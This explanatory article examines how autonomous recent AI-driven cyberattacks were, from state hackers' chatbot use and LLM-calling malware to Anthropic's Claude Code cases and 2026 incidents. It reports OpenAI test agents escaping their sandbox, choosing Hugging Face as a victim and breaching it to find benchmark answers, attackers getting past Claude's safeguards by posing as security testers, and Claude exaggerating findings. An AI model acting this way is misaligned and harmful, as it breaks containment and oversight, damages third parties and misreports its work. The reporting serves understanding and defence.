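# Are autonomous AI hacking agents already attacking real systems?

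## What counts as an autonomous AI attack, and which early cases fall short?

An autonomous AI attack is a break-in to a computer system in which an AI, rather than a person, decides what to do at each step. The AI is nearly always a large language model (LLM) such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which is trained on text and can write prose, code and commands on request. An LLM on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, like a command line or a web browser, so that it can repeatedly act, read the result and choose its next action.

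Since 2024, AI companies, security firms and governments have published many cases in which an LLM played a part in an attack on real systems. They often disagree about how large that part was. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from the word "autonomous", which people use both for a virus that gets a few commands from a chatbot and for an agent that works unattended overnight.

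### The stages of an intrusion

Most intrusions have four stages. The attacker first scouts the target to find out which machines and people it has and where they look weak. The attacker then gets in using a stolen password, a deceptive email (phishing) or an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a software flaw to gain access. From the first machine, the attacker spreads to others, usually collecting more passwords on the way. Finally, the attacker steals data by copying it out. Some attackers also use software called ransomware to encrypt the victim's files, then demand payment. A model can do all the work of one stage and none of the others, so the claim that an AI "carried out" an attack means little unless we know which stages the AI performed.

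Unsupervised attacks are much older than LLMs. The Morris worm copied itself across the early internet in 1988 without anyone steering it, and in 2016 the Mirai malware took over cameras and routers by trying factory-set passwords on one device after another. These programs are scripted bots, meaning a programmer wrote every action in advance, along with the conditions that trigger it. A bot that meets something the programmer did not foresee fails or moves on to the next address. An AI agent chooses its steps as it goes, so it can read an unfamiliar error message and try another approach. An attack that runs without a person is therefore not necessarily an AI attack, and thousands of failed logins overnight are not evidence that an LLM was involved.

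### Four levels of autonomy

It helps to sort the cases by how much a person still did.

| Level | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack | A person does the hacking and uses a model for advice, text or code | A person launches every step |
| Model-calling malware | A malicious program sends requests to an LLM while it runs and uses the replies | The programmer fixed in advance what the program requests from the model |
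| Human-directed agent | An agent carries out most steps while a person picks targets and approves key moves | The model chooses actions, but at some points the attack waits for a person |
| Unattended agent | An agent carries an attack from start to finish | No person approves the steps |

Whether an agent chooses the target is a separate question from whether it runs the attack. If a person names a company and starts an agent that then breaks in and steals data without further approval, the attack is unattended even though a person picked the victim. The reverse also happens, as when an agent scans the internet and lists weak servers for a person to break into by hand.

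An attack's autonomy is separate from its skill or success. An unattended agent may only try obvious passwords and fail, while a skilled intruder who consults a chatbot twice may steal a bank's money. Autonomy matters mainly because attacks that need no human attention are limited by computing power and money rather than by the number of people available.

### State hackers and their chatbots

The first well-documented cases were AI-assisted attacks, or preparations for them. On 14 February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had shut down accounts belonging to five government-linked hacking groups. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) and Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) give the details, using Microsoft's code names for the groups.

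Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence group, researched satellite communications and radar imaging and got help with basic scripts. Emerald Sleet, from North Korea, looked for think tanks and defence experts, researched publicly known software flaws, and drafted text probably meant for phishing. Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connects to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, generated phishing emails, including one that posed as an international development agency and another that tried to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built. The two Chinese groups, Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon, between them debugged code, translated technical papers, and researched companies and intelligence agencies. Microsoft compared some of Salmon Typhoon's queries to search engine use, and said the model refused when the group requested code that looked malicious.

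OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking beyond what people could already do with public tools. Microsoft had found no significant attacks that used the models it was monitoring. Both companies had a commercial interest in reaching these conclusions. The five groups were also only a sample of the more than 300 threat actors (people or groups that carry out or attempt attacks) that Microsoft tracked. But the descriptions of the five groups' activity support the companies' conclusions, because none includes a model operating a victim's computer.

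A year later, the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reached a similar view of Google's chatbot, Gemini, in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025). Computer Weekly's *How government hackers are trying to exploit Google Gemini AI* reported that government hackers from at least 20 countries had used Gemini, and that groups in China and Iran used it most. The hackers used it to troubleshoot code, research flaws and write phishing lures in several languages. Google later wrote in *AI risk and resilience* that these groups had mostly failed to get past Gemini's safeguards or gain any new offensive ability. Lazzaro (2025), in *Google's Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn't unlocked new attacks*, gave the same finding in the headline but qualified it with "yet".

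All of this describes models far weaker than today's. The companies' 2026 reports find wider use and, in most cases, a person still in charge. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reported in February that threat actors typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different points in an operation. Google wrote the same month that LLMs had become essential to government-backed groups for technical research, targeting and phishing. According to VPN Central's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage*, Microsoft described early experiments with agents in March but no large-scale use, which it attributed to reliability and operational problems. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) said in April that there is "typically a human-in-the-loop" behind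 these attacks. These statements describe the usual case in the first months of 2026, so a few unattended attacks would not contradict them.

### Malware that calls a model

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails that impersonated ministry officials, according to The Hacker News' *CERT-UA Discovers LAMEHUG Malware* (2025). The emails went to government bodies from a hijacked account, and the attachment contained malware that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG.

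LAMEHUG asked an LLM on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, for two sets of Windows commands. One set was to list the computer's hardware, processes and network connections, and the other was to gather the user's documents into one folder. The program then ran whatever came back and sent the results to the attackers' server. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which calls the program PROMPTSTEAL, describes it as the first malware GTIG had seen querying an LLM in live operations.

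Attackers used LAMEHUG against real targets. The extent of the damage is less clear because the Ukrainian government's summary, SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), doesn't give the number of infected machines. CERT-UA linked LAMEHUG with moderate confidence to APT28, also known as Forest Blizzard, which had used OpenAI's models to research radar the year before.

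The LLM played only a small part in the attack, however. LAMEHUG's developers had already decided what to look for and where to send it, and the LLM only translated those decisions into commands that any competent programmer could have written into the program. LAMEHUG did not return the results to the LLM or let it choose the next step.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group found PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program, in early June 2025. It requests new versions of its own source code from Gemini so that antivirus software will not recognise it, and one variant contained an instruction to do this every hour. In the code that Google examined, the developer had disabled the self-rewriting function and capped the number of calls to Gemini. Google judged that the program could not yet compromise a victim's device or network.

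Google nevertheless opened that publication by announcing that adversaries were deploying "novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". Of the five programs it then listed, it marked only LAMEHUG, QUIETVAULT and FRUITSHELL as observed in operations. QUIETVAULT steals login credentials and uses AI tools already on the infected machine to search for more secrets. FRUITSHELL carries text meant to confuse AI-based security systems, which is different from using a model to help with the attack. Google marked the other two, PROMPTFLUX and PromptLock, as experimental.

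In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced the discovery of PromptLock, which it described as the first AI-powered ransomware. Its researchers had found the code on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for scanning. The program used an open-weight OpenAI model, which anyone can download and run, to inspect files, copy them out and write a ransom note. ESET told reporters at the time that the code looked unfinished or like a proof of concept, but it knew nothing about the code's origin except that the uploader was in the United States.

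The uploader was a research team at New York University. Md Raz, a doctoral student there, told CyberScoop that the team had uploaded its prototype to VirusTotal during final testing and that ESET had found it there without knowing it was academic work (*NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'*). ESET learned of its origin two days after announcing the discovery, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. The company corrected its posts but maintained that it was the first known case of AI-powered ransomware, which is true if a laboratory prototype counts as a case.

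PromptLock's design was more autonomous than LAMEHUG's. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz et al., 2025) describes how its LLM handles everything from scouting the files on a machine to extortion, with no person involved. But Raz and colleagues ran it under controlled conditions, without the means to spread to other machines or persist on them, and it attacked nobody. Establishing that someone has used a program on a victim takes more evidence than a file on VirusTotal, which shows only what the program could do.

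PROMPTSPY, an Android program that ESET (2026) announced in February, has the same gap. It sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen, and Gemini returns where to tap. The program taps, sends the new screen, and repeats until Gemini's output confirms that the malicious app is pinned in the list of recent apps, where the user cannot easily close it. A fixed script does this badly because the gesture for pinning an app varies between phones.

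This is a loop, so PROMPTSPY meets the definition of an agent for that one task. The rest of the program gives a human operator remote control of the phone, so the intrusion as a whole still depends on a person.

ESET had not seen PROMPTSPY on any of its customers' devices and thought it might be a proof of concept. But in its longer analysis, *PromptSpy ushers in era Android threats using GenAI*, ESET would not rule out victims, citing a website that had apparently distributed the program, a fake bank page in Spanish, and samples uploaded from Argentina.

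ESET initially wrote that PROMPTSPY's prompt was predefined and could not be changed. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from May, says that the goal comes from a separate part of the program, and Google inferred that the developers intended the AI component for many kinds of task on the phone. If that is right, PROMPTSPY is closer to an agent than ESET supposed. But this is an inference about the developers' intentions, and the only task anyone has described in detail is pinning the app.

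### Where the evidence comes from

What can be known about a person's role depends on where the evidence was lying. There are four main places.

The AI provider's logs are the most direct evidence. They record the requests, the replies and the times between them, so an investigator can see whether someone was typing instructions every few minutes or had started an agent and left it to run. They can also expose the attacker, as when an Iranian group described by Google pasted a script into Gemini for help, revealing the address of its own control server and an encryption key. Anthropic's two cases from 2025 rest largely on records of this kind. But a provider sees only the use of its own models, so it cannot follow an attacker who switches to a competitor or detect one who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. It also may not know whether a command worked on the victim's machine.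 The provider decides what to publish, and outsiders cannot check the logs.

The victim's emails, network logs and infected machines can establish that an attack happened and what the attacker took. They give little evidence of who chose the commands, because a command looks the same whether a person, a script or an LLM issued it. Great speed suggests a machine, but it doesn't distinguish an LLM from a script. Malware that calls a model is the exception, because the program left on the computer contains its requests to the model, which is how outsiders know exactly what LAMEHUG requested.

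Researchers sometimes find an attacker's own server left open to the internet. It may hold the operator's instructions, the agent's record of its actions, a list of targets and stolen files. This is the source most likely to show both what the person ordered and what the agent did. However, these finds happen by accident, and careless attackers are over-represented in them. The files may be incomplete and will not include instructions given elsewhere, and a break-in at a listed target still needs to be confirmed by the victim or the stolen data.

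The last source is the honeypot, a decoy computer left open to attack so that its owner can watch what arrives. The research group Palisade has used one to look for AI agents. The owner can add a prompt injection to the decoy, which is text meant to change what an LLM does when the LLM reads it. An ordinary script will ignore the text, while an LLM may follow it and reveal itself. A honeypot can therefore detect an LLM that is choosing commands, but it misses attackers who target particular organisations and never touch the decoy. It also records only one end of the connection, so it can't show whether the person who started the agent has forgotten about it or is approving each move.

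## How autonomous were the attacks Anthropic reported in 2025?

In 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported two cases in which Claude did much of the hacking. The attackers in both cases used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. People were involved in both attacks, but it is hard to establish how much they did, because nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose descriptions don't always agree.

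### The extortion case

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal the company calls GTG-2002, who stole organisations' data and threatened to publish it unless they paid. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and occasionally more. Anthropic did not say whether anyone paid.

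Claude took part at every stage. It scanned thousands of the gateways staff use to connect to an office network from home, looking for weak ones. Inside a network, it located the important servers and collected passwords. It also wrote malware. It extracted and sorted files from victims including a defence contractor and a financial institution. It then analysed the stolen financial records to set a ransom, wrote the ransom notes, and drew up "profit plans" that compared extorting the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing the individuals named in it.

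The criminal set the goal and wrote a file of standing instructions, which contained preferred methods and a scheme for ranking targets. Anthropic also printed sample summaries of the sessions, but it labels them "simulated", so they are illustrations rather than records. In the samples, the operator asks Claude Code to do specific things, such as repair a broken tool or find the financial systems, and gives up on some targets. The operator has also switched off Claude Code's requests for confirmation and told it to start on the next victim when it finishes with one.

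Anthropic has given mixed impressions of how closely this person directed Claude. In August it wrote that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including which data to steal. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. But Anthropic also wrote in August that Claude gave guidance and "real-time assistance" during live break-ins, which suggests that someone was at a keyboard asking for help. In November, Anthropic compared the case with a newer one and wrote that humans had been "very much still in the loop" in the earlier case.

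GTG-2002 is best classed as a human-directed agent, because Claude went beyond assistance by running commands on victims' networks while a person directed it. How often that person stepped in is unknown.

### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code and spent ten days investigating. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, had tried to break into about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. Anthropic described the campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, and in a shorter post of the same title.

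The group had built software, which Anthropic calls a framework, that passed tasks to many copies of Claude, tracked their progress and connected them to hacking tools. These were standard open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. The operators posed as security testers to get Claude to cooperate.

People chose the targets. Once an operator had entered a target, Claude scouted it without further guidance and listed the systems it found, often while other copies of Claude scouted other targets. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude did not start testing those systems for weaknesses until a human had reviewed the list (*China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*).

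To break into a network, Claude searched for flaws, wrote exploit code, checked whether it would work and reported the result. A human operator then decided whether to go ahead. In Anthropic's example, Claude worked for one to four hours, including a first look around inside the network, and the operator worked for two to ten minutes.

After a break-in, Claude collected passwords and digital certificates, tried them on other systems and worked out what each one opened. Anthropic is inconsistent about the human role at this stage. It says in one passage that people authorised the use of stolen credentials to spread through the network, and in another that they authorised access only to "particularly sensitive systems".

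Claude acted most autonomously when stealing data. It searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by their value as intelligence. In another of Anthropic's examples, this took Claude two to six hours, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. Claude kept notes throughout so that one operator could take over from another. Anthropic believes the group later passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

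In total, people made "perhaps 4-6" critical decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic.

Claude frequently exaggerated its findings, and sometimes it reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic wrote that the attackers therefore had to validate every result carefully, and that this remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such careful validation is hard to reconcile with the two to ten minutes of review in Anthropic's example. Either the operators checked less than Anthropic supposed, or they did their checking outside the period Anthropic timed.

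Anthropic also initially overstated the attack's speed. Its post put the peak at thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a rate roughly a thousand times lower. In its full report, Anthropic treats the speed as proof of "an autonomous model", but the framework could have sent requests that quickly even if Claude was only filling in small steps of a plan that people had programmed.

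### What the 80 to 90 percent figure counts

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work in the case. It based the estimate on its own logs, using the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and "activity patterns", but has not published a tally or its method.

Anthropic has also described Claude's share of the work in several ways. It wrote in its full report that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of "tactical" work, and in its public post that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of "the campaign". Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified to Congress in December (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Graham's written statement applied the figure to the campaign's tasks and attributed the remaining 10 to 20 percent to people reviewing Claude's output and directing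 it.

These are different quantities. Counting only tactical work leaves out the strategic decisions, which the operators kept for themselves. Graham's description also seems to leave out building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the system and "human intensive". The total also excludes anything the operators did by hand or with another company's model.

Measuring by working time would give Claude a larger share. In Anthropic's two timed examples, humans accounted for only about 3 to 5 percent of the combined working time. Claude's share of the campaign could therefore be about 95 percent or well below 80 percent, depending on what one counts.

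An invented example shows why even an accurate percentage would not tell us who was in control. Suppose that a break-in takes 100 actions and an agent performs 90 of them: 50 scans, 25 password attempts and 15 file copies. A person performs the other ten:

- choosing the company to attack (1)
- picking which of six suspected weaknesses to try (1)
- rejecting findings that turn out to be false (3)
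- approving the use of stolen passwords (2)
- choosing the database to search (1)
- calling a halt when a defender appears (1)
- deciding which files to keep (1)

Without this person, the agent might have attacked the wrong server with a password that didn't work. If the person had instead clicked "approve" ten times without reading anything, the agent's share would still be 90 percent, but removing the person would change nothing. If the agent ran every scan twice, its share would rise to 93 percent (140 of 150 actions) without any change in who decides.

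The evidence suggests that the GTG-1002 attack would have stalled or gone wrong without human operators. Graham testified that it "still fundamentally required a human operator" at several points, and reviewers had to check Claude's work for false findings. The attack's timing, which Anthropic cited as evidence that the group was Chinese, also suggests that it depended on people, since an unattended agent would have had no need to stop. According to Klein and Graham, the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took lunch breaks, and stopped for weekends and a Chinese holiday.

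GTG-1002 was therefore a human-directed agent too, although it needed much less direction than the extortion case. Klein estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. If that is right, the saving in labour matters more than the percentage, because one skilled operator could attack many more organisations at once.

### Objections to Anthropic's account

Many security researchers doubted the November report, most commonly because nobody outside Anthropic could check it. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which such reports normally include. These are traces, such as web addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can look for on their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained no "actionable intelligence". A specialist known as djnn, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash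 over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, complained that little of it was verifiable. The Stack noted that the security firm Volexity had published indicators a month earlier for another group that it believed was using LLMs.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has agreements. This helps those partners, but everyone else still has to take Anthropic's word. Even published indicators would not show whether a human or the AI chose the commands. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked for more useful evidence: the prompts, the code, the failures, and how often humans had to intervene. Graham did not provide this evidence when he testified a month later.

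Others questioned the link to China. The Grugq, a security researcher, asked why Chinese hackers would need Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state group would use a closely monitored American model instead of a private one, and suggested to CyberScoop that the hackers wanted to be seen. Graham offered the simpler explanation that they chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent. Klein said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security, but that he could not disclose all the evidence. The public evidence is weak, since working hours are easy to fake. But the attack would be just as autonomous if the operators were from another country.

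Beaumont also objected that the attackers "aren't inventing something new". Ars Technica, in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), compared Claude to hacking toolkits that have existed for decades and questioned how useful the automation was when so few of the attacks succeeded. Beaumont thought the effect on defenders "should likely be zero" because existing detection methods would still work, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Marcus Hutchins, another prominent researcher, apparently held a similar view. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025) said Hutchins thought most organisations mainly need better basic defences.

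Anthropic concedes much of this. Graham told Congress that the campaign used no fundamentally new techniques and that most of the attempts failed. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed that the attacks were "trivial" but thought that critics who stopped there had missed the point. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that Wilkes was worried because the AI largely ran the sequence of steps itself. Wilkes has the stronger argument about autonomy, which does not depend on skill or success. The low success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the same 30 targets a human team would have breached.

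When US senator Chris Murphy expressed alarm about the case, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being "played by people who want regulatory capture" and that Anthropic was using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Daniel Card, a security consultant, called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

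Anthropic had something to gain from the report. A story about Claude doing the work of ten hackers advertises Claude, and Graham used the case in Congress to argue for keeping advanced chips from China. But his three immediate recommendations were government testing of models, sharing of threat intelligence and better tools for defenders, none of which would ban open models. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had a stake because it was giving away its own models. The report also included details that embarrassed Anthropic, such as attackers getting past Claude's safeguards and Claude making things up. Anthropic's commercial interest is a better reason to doubt its framing of the attacks than to doubt the events themselves. For example, Anthropic changed how it described the extortion case although the facts stayed the same.

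Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that Claude could do what Anthropic described. He told Ars Technica that it made no sense for attackers to get what they wanted 90 percent of the time when everyone else had to deal with "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips". Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, also found the 90 percent figure hard to believe and called the operation "a hybrid model" of AI and human work.

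Tentler's comparison is not quite fair to Anthropic's account. Claude also hallucinated for the attackers, inventing passwords, and they had to put a lot of engineering into the framework to get useful work out of it. Seun Ajao, a data scientist at Manchester Metropolitan University, thought the autonomy was probably overstated but that details such as the correction of false findings "ring true". There was also evidence from a Stanford study, which Michael Coates, a former security chief at Twitter, described to the House Committee on Homeland Security. In that study, an AI agent outperformed nine of ten human participants at finding flaws in a live network. The cases from 2026 have since made Tentler's doubt harder to sustain.

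### Congress, China and MITRE

American politicians mostly took Anthropic's account as established. On 26 November 2025 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Its letter repeats the 80 to 90 percent figure and relies on Anthropic's report and a Wall Street Journal article to describe the attack. The committee's press office was more cautious. The full headline of its *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) calls the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which is a fair description.

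Anthropic sent Graham to the hearing on 17 December. Representative Josh Brecheen said the case showed that complex attacks could now proceed with "little to no human interaction", although Graham had written in his statement that this attack could not. Representative Seth Magaziner used the case to criticise the sale of advanced Nvidia chips to China. He called it the first AI-powered cyberattack on the United States, while Graham described the targets in his statement as "foreign governments and global companies". No member asked how Anthropic had calculated the 80 to 90 percent figure. The hearing put Anthropic's claims on the record under oath but produced no independent evidence for them.

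A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking, according to a New York Times report cited in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

The American non-profit MITRE has an entry for the campaign, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, in ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attack techniques. The entry attributes the attack to a "likely China nexus" group, which is more tentative than Anthropic's "high confidence", and lists more than 20 techniques the attackers used. Defenders can use the list to compare the campaign with others, but MITRE took the techniques almost entirely from Anthropic's report, so the list isn't a second source.

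## Which attacks in 2026 ran without a person directing each step?

At least one attack on a real company in 2026 ran from start to finish without anyone approving its steps, but it began as a laboratory test that went wrong. The evidence that hostile hackers have carried out such an attack is weaker. In November, Google reported a system built to break into websites unattended, but did not say how often it had succeeded. In most of the other cases, a person still chose the targets, supplied the way in or supervised the agent.

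### Agents with permission to attack

Companies often pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and some testers now use AI agents. In 2025 an agent built by XBOW reached first place in the US ranking on HackerOne, a platform where companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a simulated company network. The model completed a 32-step attack in three of ten attempts.

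These results show that agents can carry out long attacks, but not that criminals' agents do. XBOW's targets had invited people to look for flaws, and XBOW's staff reviewed the agent's findings before submitting them. The institute's network had no defenders to notice an intruder and shut it out. A criminal also has to pick victims, find a model that won't refuse the task and turn the access into money.

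Models' success rates also depend on the test. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the strongest models solved only about 10 to 20 percent of the tasks in the ExploitGym and CyberGym benchmarks. One of these benchmarks led to the year's best-documented autonomous attack.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the website that hosts AI models, announced that an intruder had broken into its internal systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The intruder got in through software that processes uploaded datasets, then collected credentials and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. The company did not know who was responsible or which model they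 had used.

Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were the intruder. According to its technical report, OpenAI had been using ExploitGym to measure how well the models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The models were working as agents in a test environment meant to keep them off the internet, but on 8 July they began to get out of it.

The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test tasks. They found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used those credentials and flaws in the site's software to break in. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

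The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also gained administrator-level access to a group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, or with the software it distributes.

No person approved these steps, because OpenAI didn't know about the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the break-in, when it connected the attack to suspicious activity it had noticed the day before. The agents also chose the victim themselves. They shared credentials and tools by leaving messages for one another on an internal server.

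OpenAI's staff had earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked out the internal server they were using. OpenAI blocked the route the agents had taken and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day the agents started using another route.

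This was an autonomous attack in the wild, because Hugging Face's systems were real and the company had not agreed to be attacked. No criminal was behind it; OpenAI had given the agents test tasks, and they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. The case shows that agents can carry out a serious intrusion without help. It is weaker evidence of what criminals can do, because they do not have OpenAI's unreleased models.

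The SANS Internet Storm Center advised readers to treat OpenAI's story as "marketing until it is independently corroborated", because escaping and hacking a partner makes a model sound powerful. It also noted that OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards. But it did not dispute that the models acted autonomously, and it called their techniques "mundane" by comparison.

There is less reason to suspect marketing here than in Anthropic's report on GTG-1002. The victim published first, when it thought an unknown attacker was responsible, and its account matches OpenAI's on the main points. OpenAI later hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. It also had two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, assess the models' behaviour, and said the two organisations would publish their own report.

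Hugging Face's first account also shows the limits of what a victim can learn from its own records. The company correctly recognised that an agent had carried out the attack, but it supposed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. It could not tell from its logs that the attack was an accident.

In another such accident, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

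### Google's reports from May to November

Google's threat intelligence group described hostile hackers handing more of their work to AI as the year went on. In May it reported that criminals had used AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw the vendor doesn't yet know about. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) called this the first confirmed case of its kind. The criminals planned to use the exploit against many targets, but their own mistakes probably interfered, and the vendor has since fixed the flaw. This was an AI-assisted attack, since people planned and ran it.

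The September report described attackers who took over a cloud account or server and then used agents to steal login credentials in bulk. They planned, built and launched the operation in less than six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. A Chinese-linked espionage group was also trying to build an agent that could scout targets and decide what to do next, but CyberInsider reported that it had not got beyond attempts. SecurityBrief Asia called the change incremental. At the end of October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) still described the newest intrusions as "highly-automated", which does not rule out human involvement.

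On 16 November, Google announced that agentic attacks had crossed "a significant threshold". Its main evidence was a system called exploit_agent, which it found on a server the operator had left exposed to the internet.

The system connects several agents to leading commercial models and local models. When the maker of a popular web application releases a patch, an agent called exploit_agent compares the old and new code to find the flaw that the patch fixes, then writes and runs an exploit. In *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, Markovic (2026) quotes Google as saying that attackers had done this "without a human in the loop for the first time".

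The server also held stolen victim data and scripts for guessing passwords. Other scripts installed webshells (hidden programs that let an attacker control a web server) or removed ones left by rivals. Based on the victim data, the operator appeared interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

Google inferred that the operators spoke Russian because comments in the code were in Russian. One was an instruction to enter some access keys "right here, not in the chat" (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). That sounds like a note from a chatbot to the person it was writing the file for. If so, the operator used Russian with the chatbot, which is fairly good evidence that they speak it but little evidence of where they are.

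No step between the patch and the break-in needs a person's approval. It is less clear what exploit_agent achieved, because Google has not published the number of successful break-ins. The operator did steal data from victims, but could have done so with the password-guessing scripts. The system is also described as a "pilot" in another comment in the configuration file, which suggests a trial.

Google's claim also covers only part of an attack. The sentence that reporters quoted describes finding and exploiting flaws to get into a system, but does not mention spreading to other machines or stealing data. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, went further, reporting that Google's analysts believed no human was involved "at any stage of the intrusion". On the published evidence, exploit_agent gets into systems unattended, and the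 human role after that is unknown.

It is also somewhat unclear how much Google changed its mind. Riley wrote that in September Google had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets, and that exploit_agent changed this. But according to CyberInsider, Google said in September only that it had not seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of zero-days. Exploit_agent targets flaws that vendors have already patched, so it would not contradict this narrower statement. Google thinks patched flaws may be a more efficient use of LLMs for attackers, because a patch limits how much code the model has to study.

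### The PaperCut campaign

In late August, attackers began exploiting two previously unknown flaws in PaperCut, which organisations use to manage their printers. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, the security company Huntress and other researchers had used LLMs to produce working exploits. A much larger wave of attacks began four days after the disclosure.

In *Agents Gone Wild*, GreyNoise, which sells data on internet attacks, calls this wave of PaperCut attacks an "AI-orchestrated" campaign. It counted 440 compromised PaperCut installations in 48 countries. The attacker broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. Markovic (2026) put the total number of organisations breached at 395.

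An ordinary script with a working exploit could also reach 11 victims in 26 seconds, so the attacker's actions inside the networks are better evidence of whether an agent was involved. Riley reported that in one case the attacker went from the first machine to domain administrator within minutes, gaining control over the organisation's accounts and computers. Networks differ, so a fixed script is less likely to manage this than an agent or a skilled person who adapts to what they find.

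Published descriptions of the AI's role vary widely. The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026) mentions hundreds of agents in its headline but "AI-assisted workflows" in its summary, and attributes them to a suspected Russian-speaking actor. Riley wrote that the attacker was believed to have used LLMs to build the exploits.

How autonomous the attack was depends on how the operator used AI. If the operator used an LLM to write the exploit and then launched it with a script, it was a large-scale AI-assisted attack. If hundreds of agents each worked through a victim's network, a single operator could hardly have approved every step. GreyNoise's account better fits the second case. Even then, a person probably chose PaperCut as the target and started the campaign, and it is unclear how much they did afterwards.

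### What people did in the other cases

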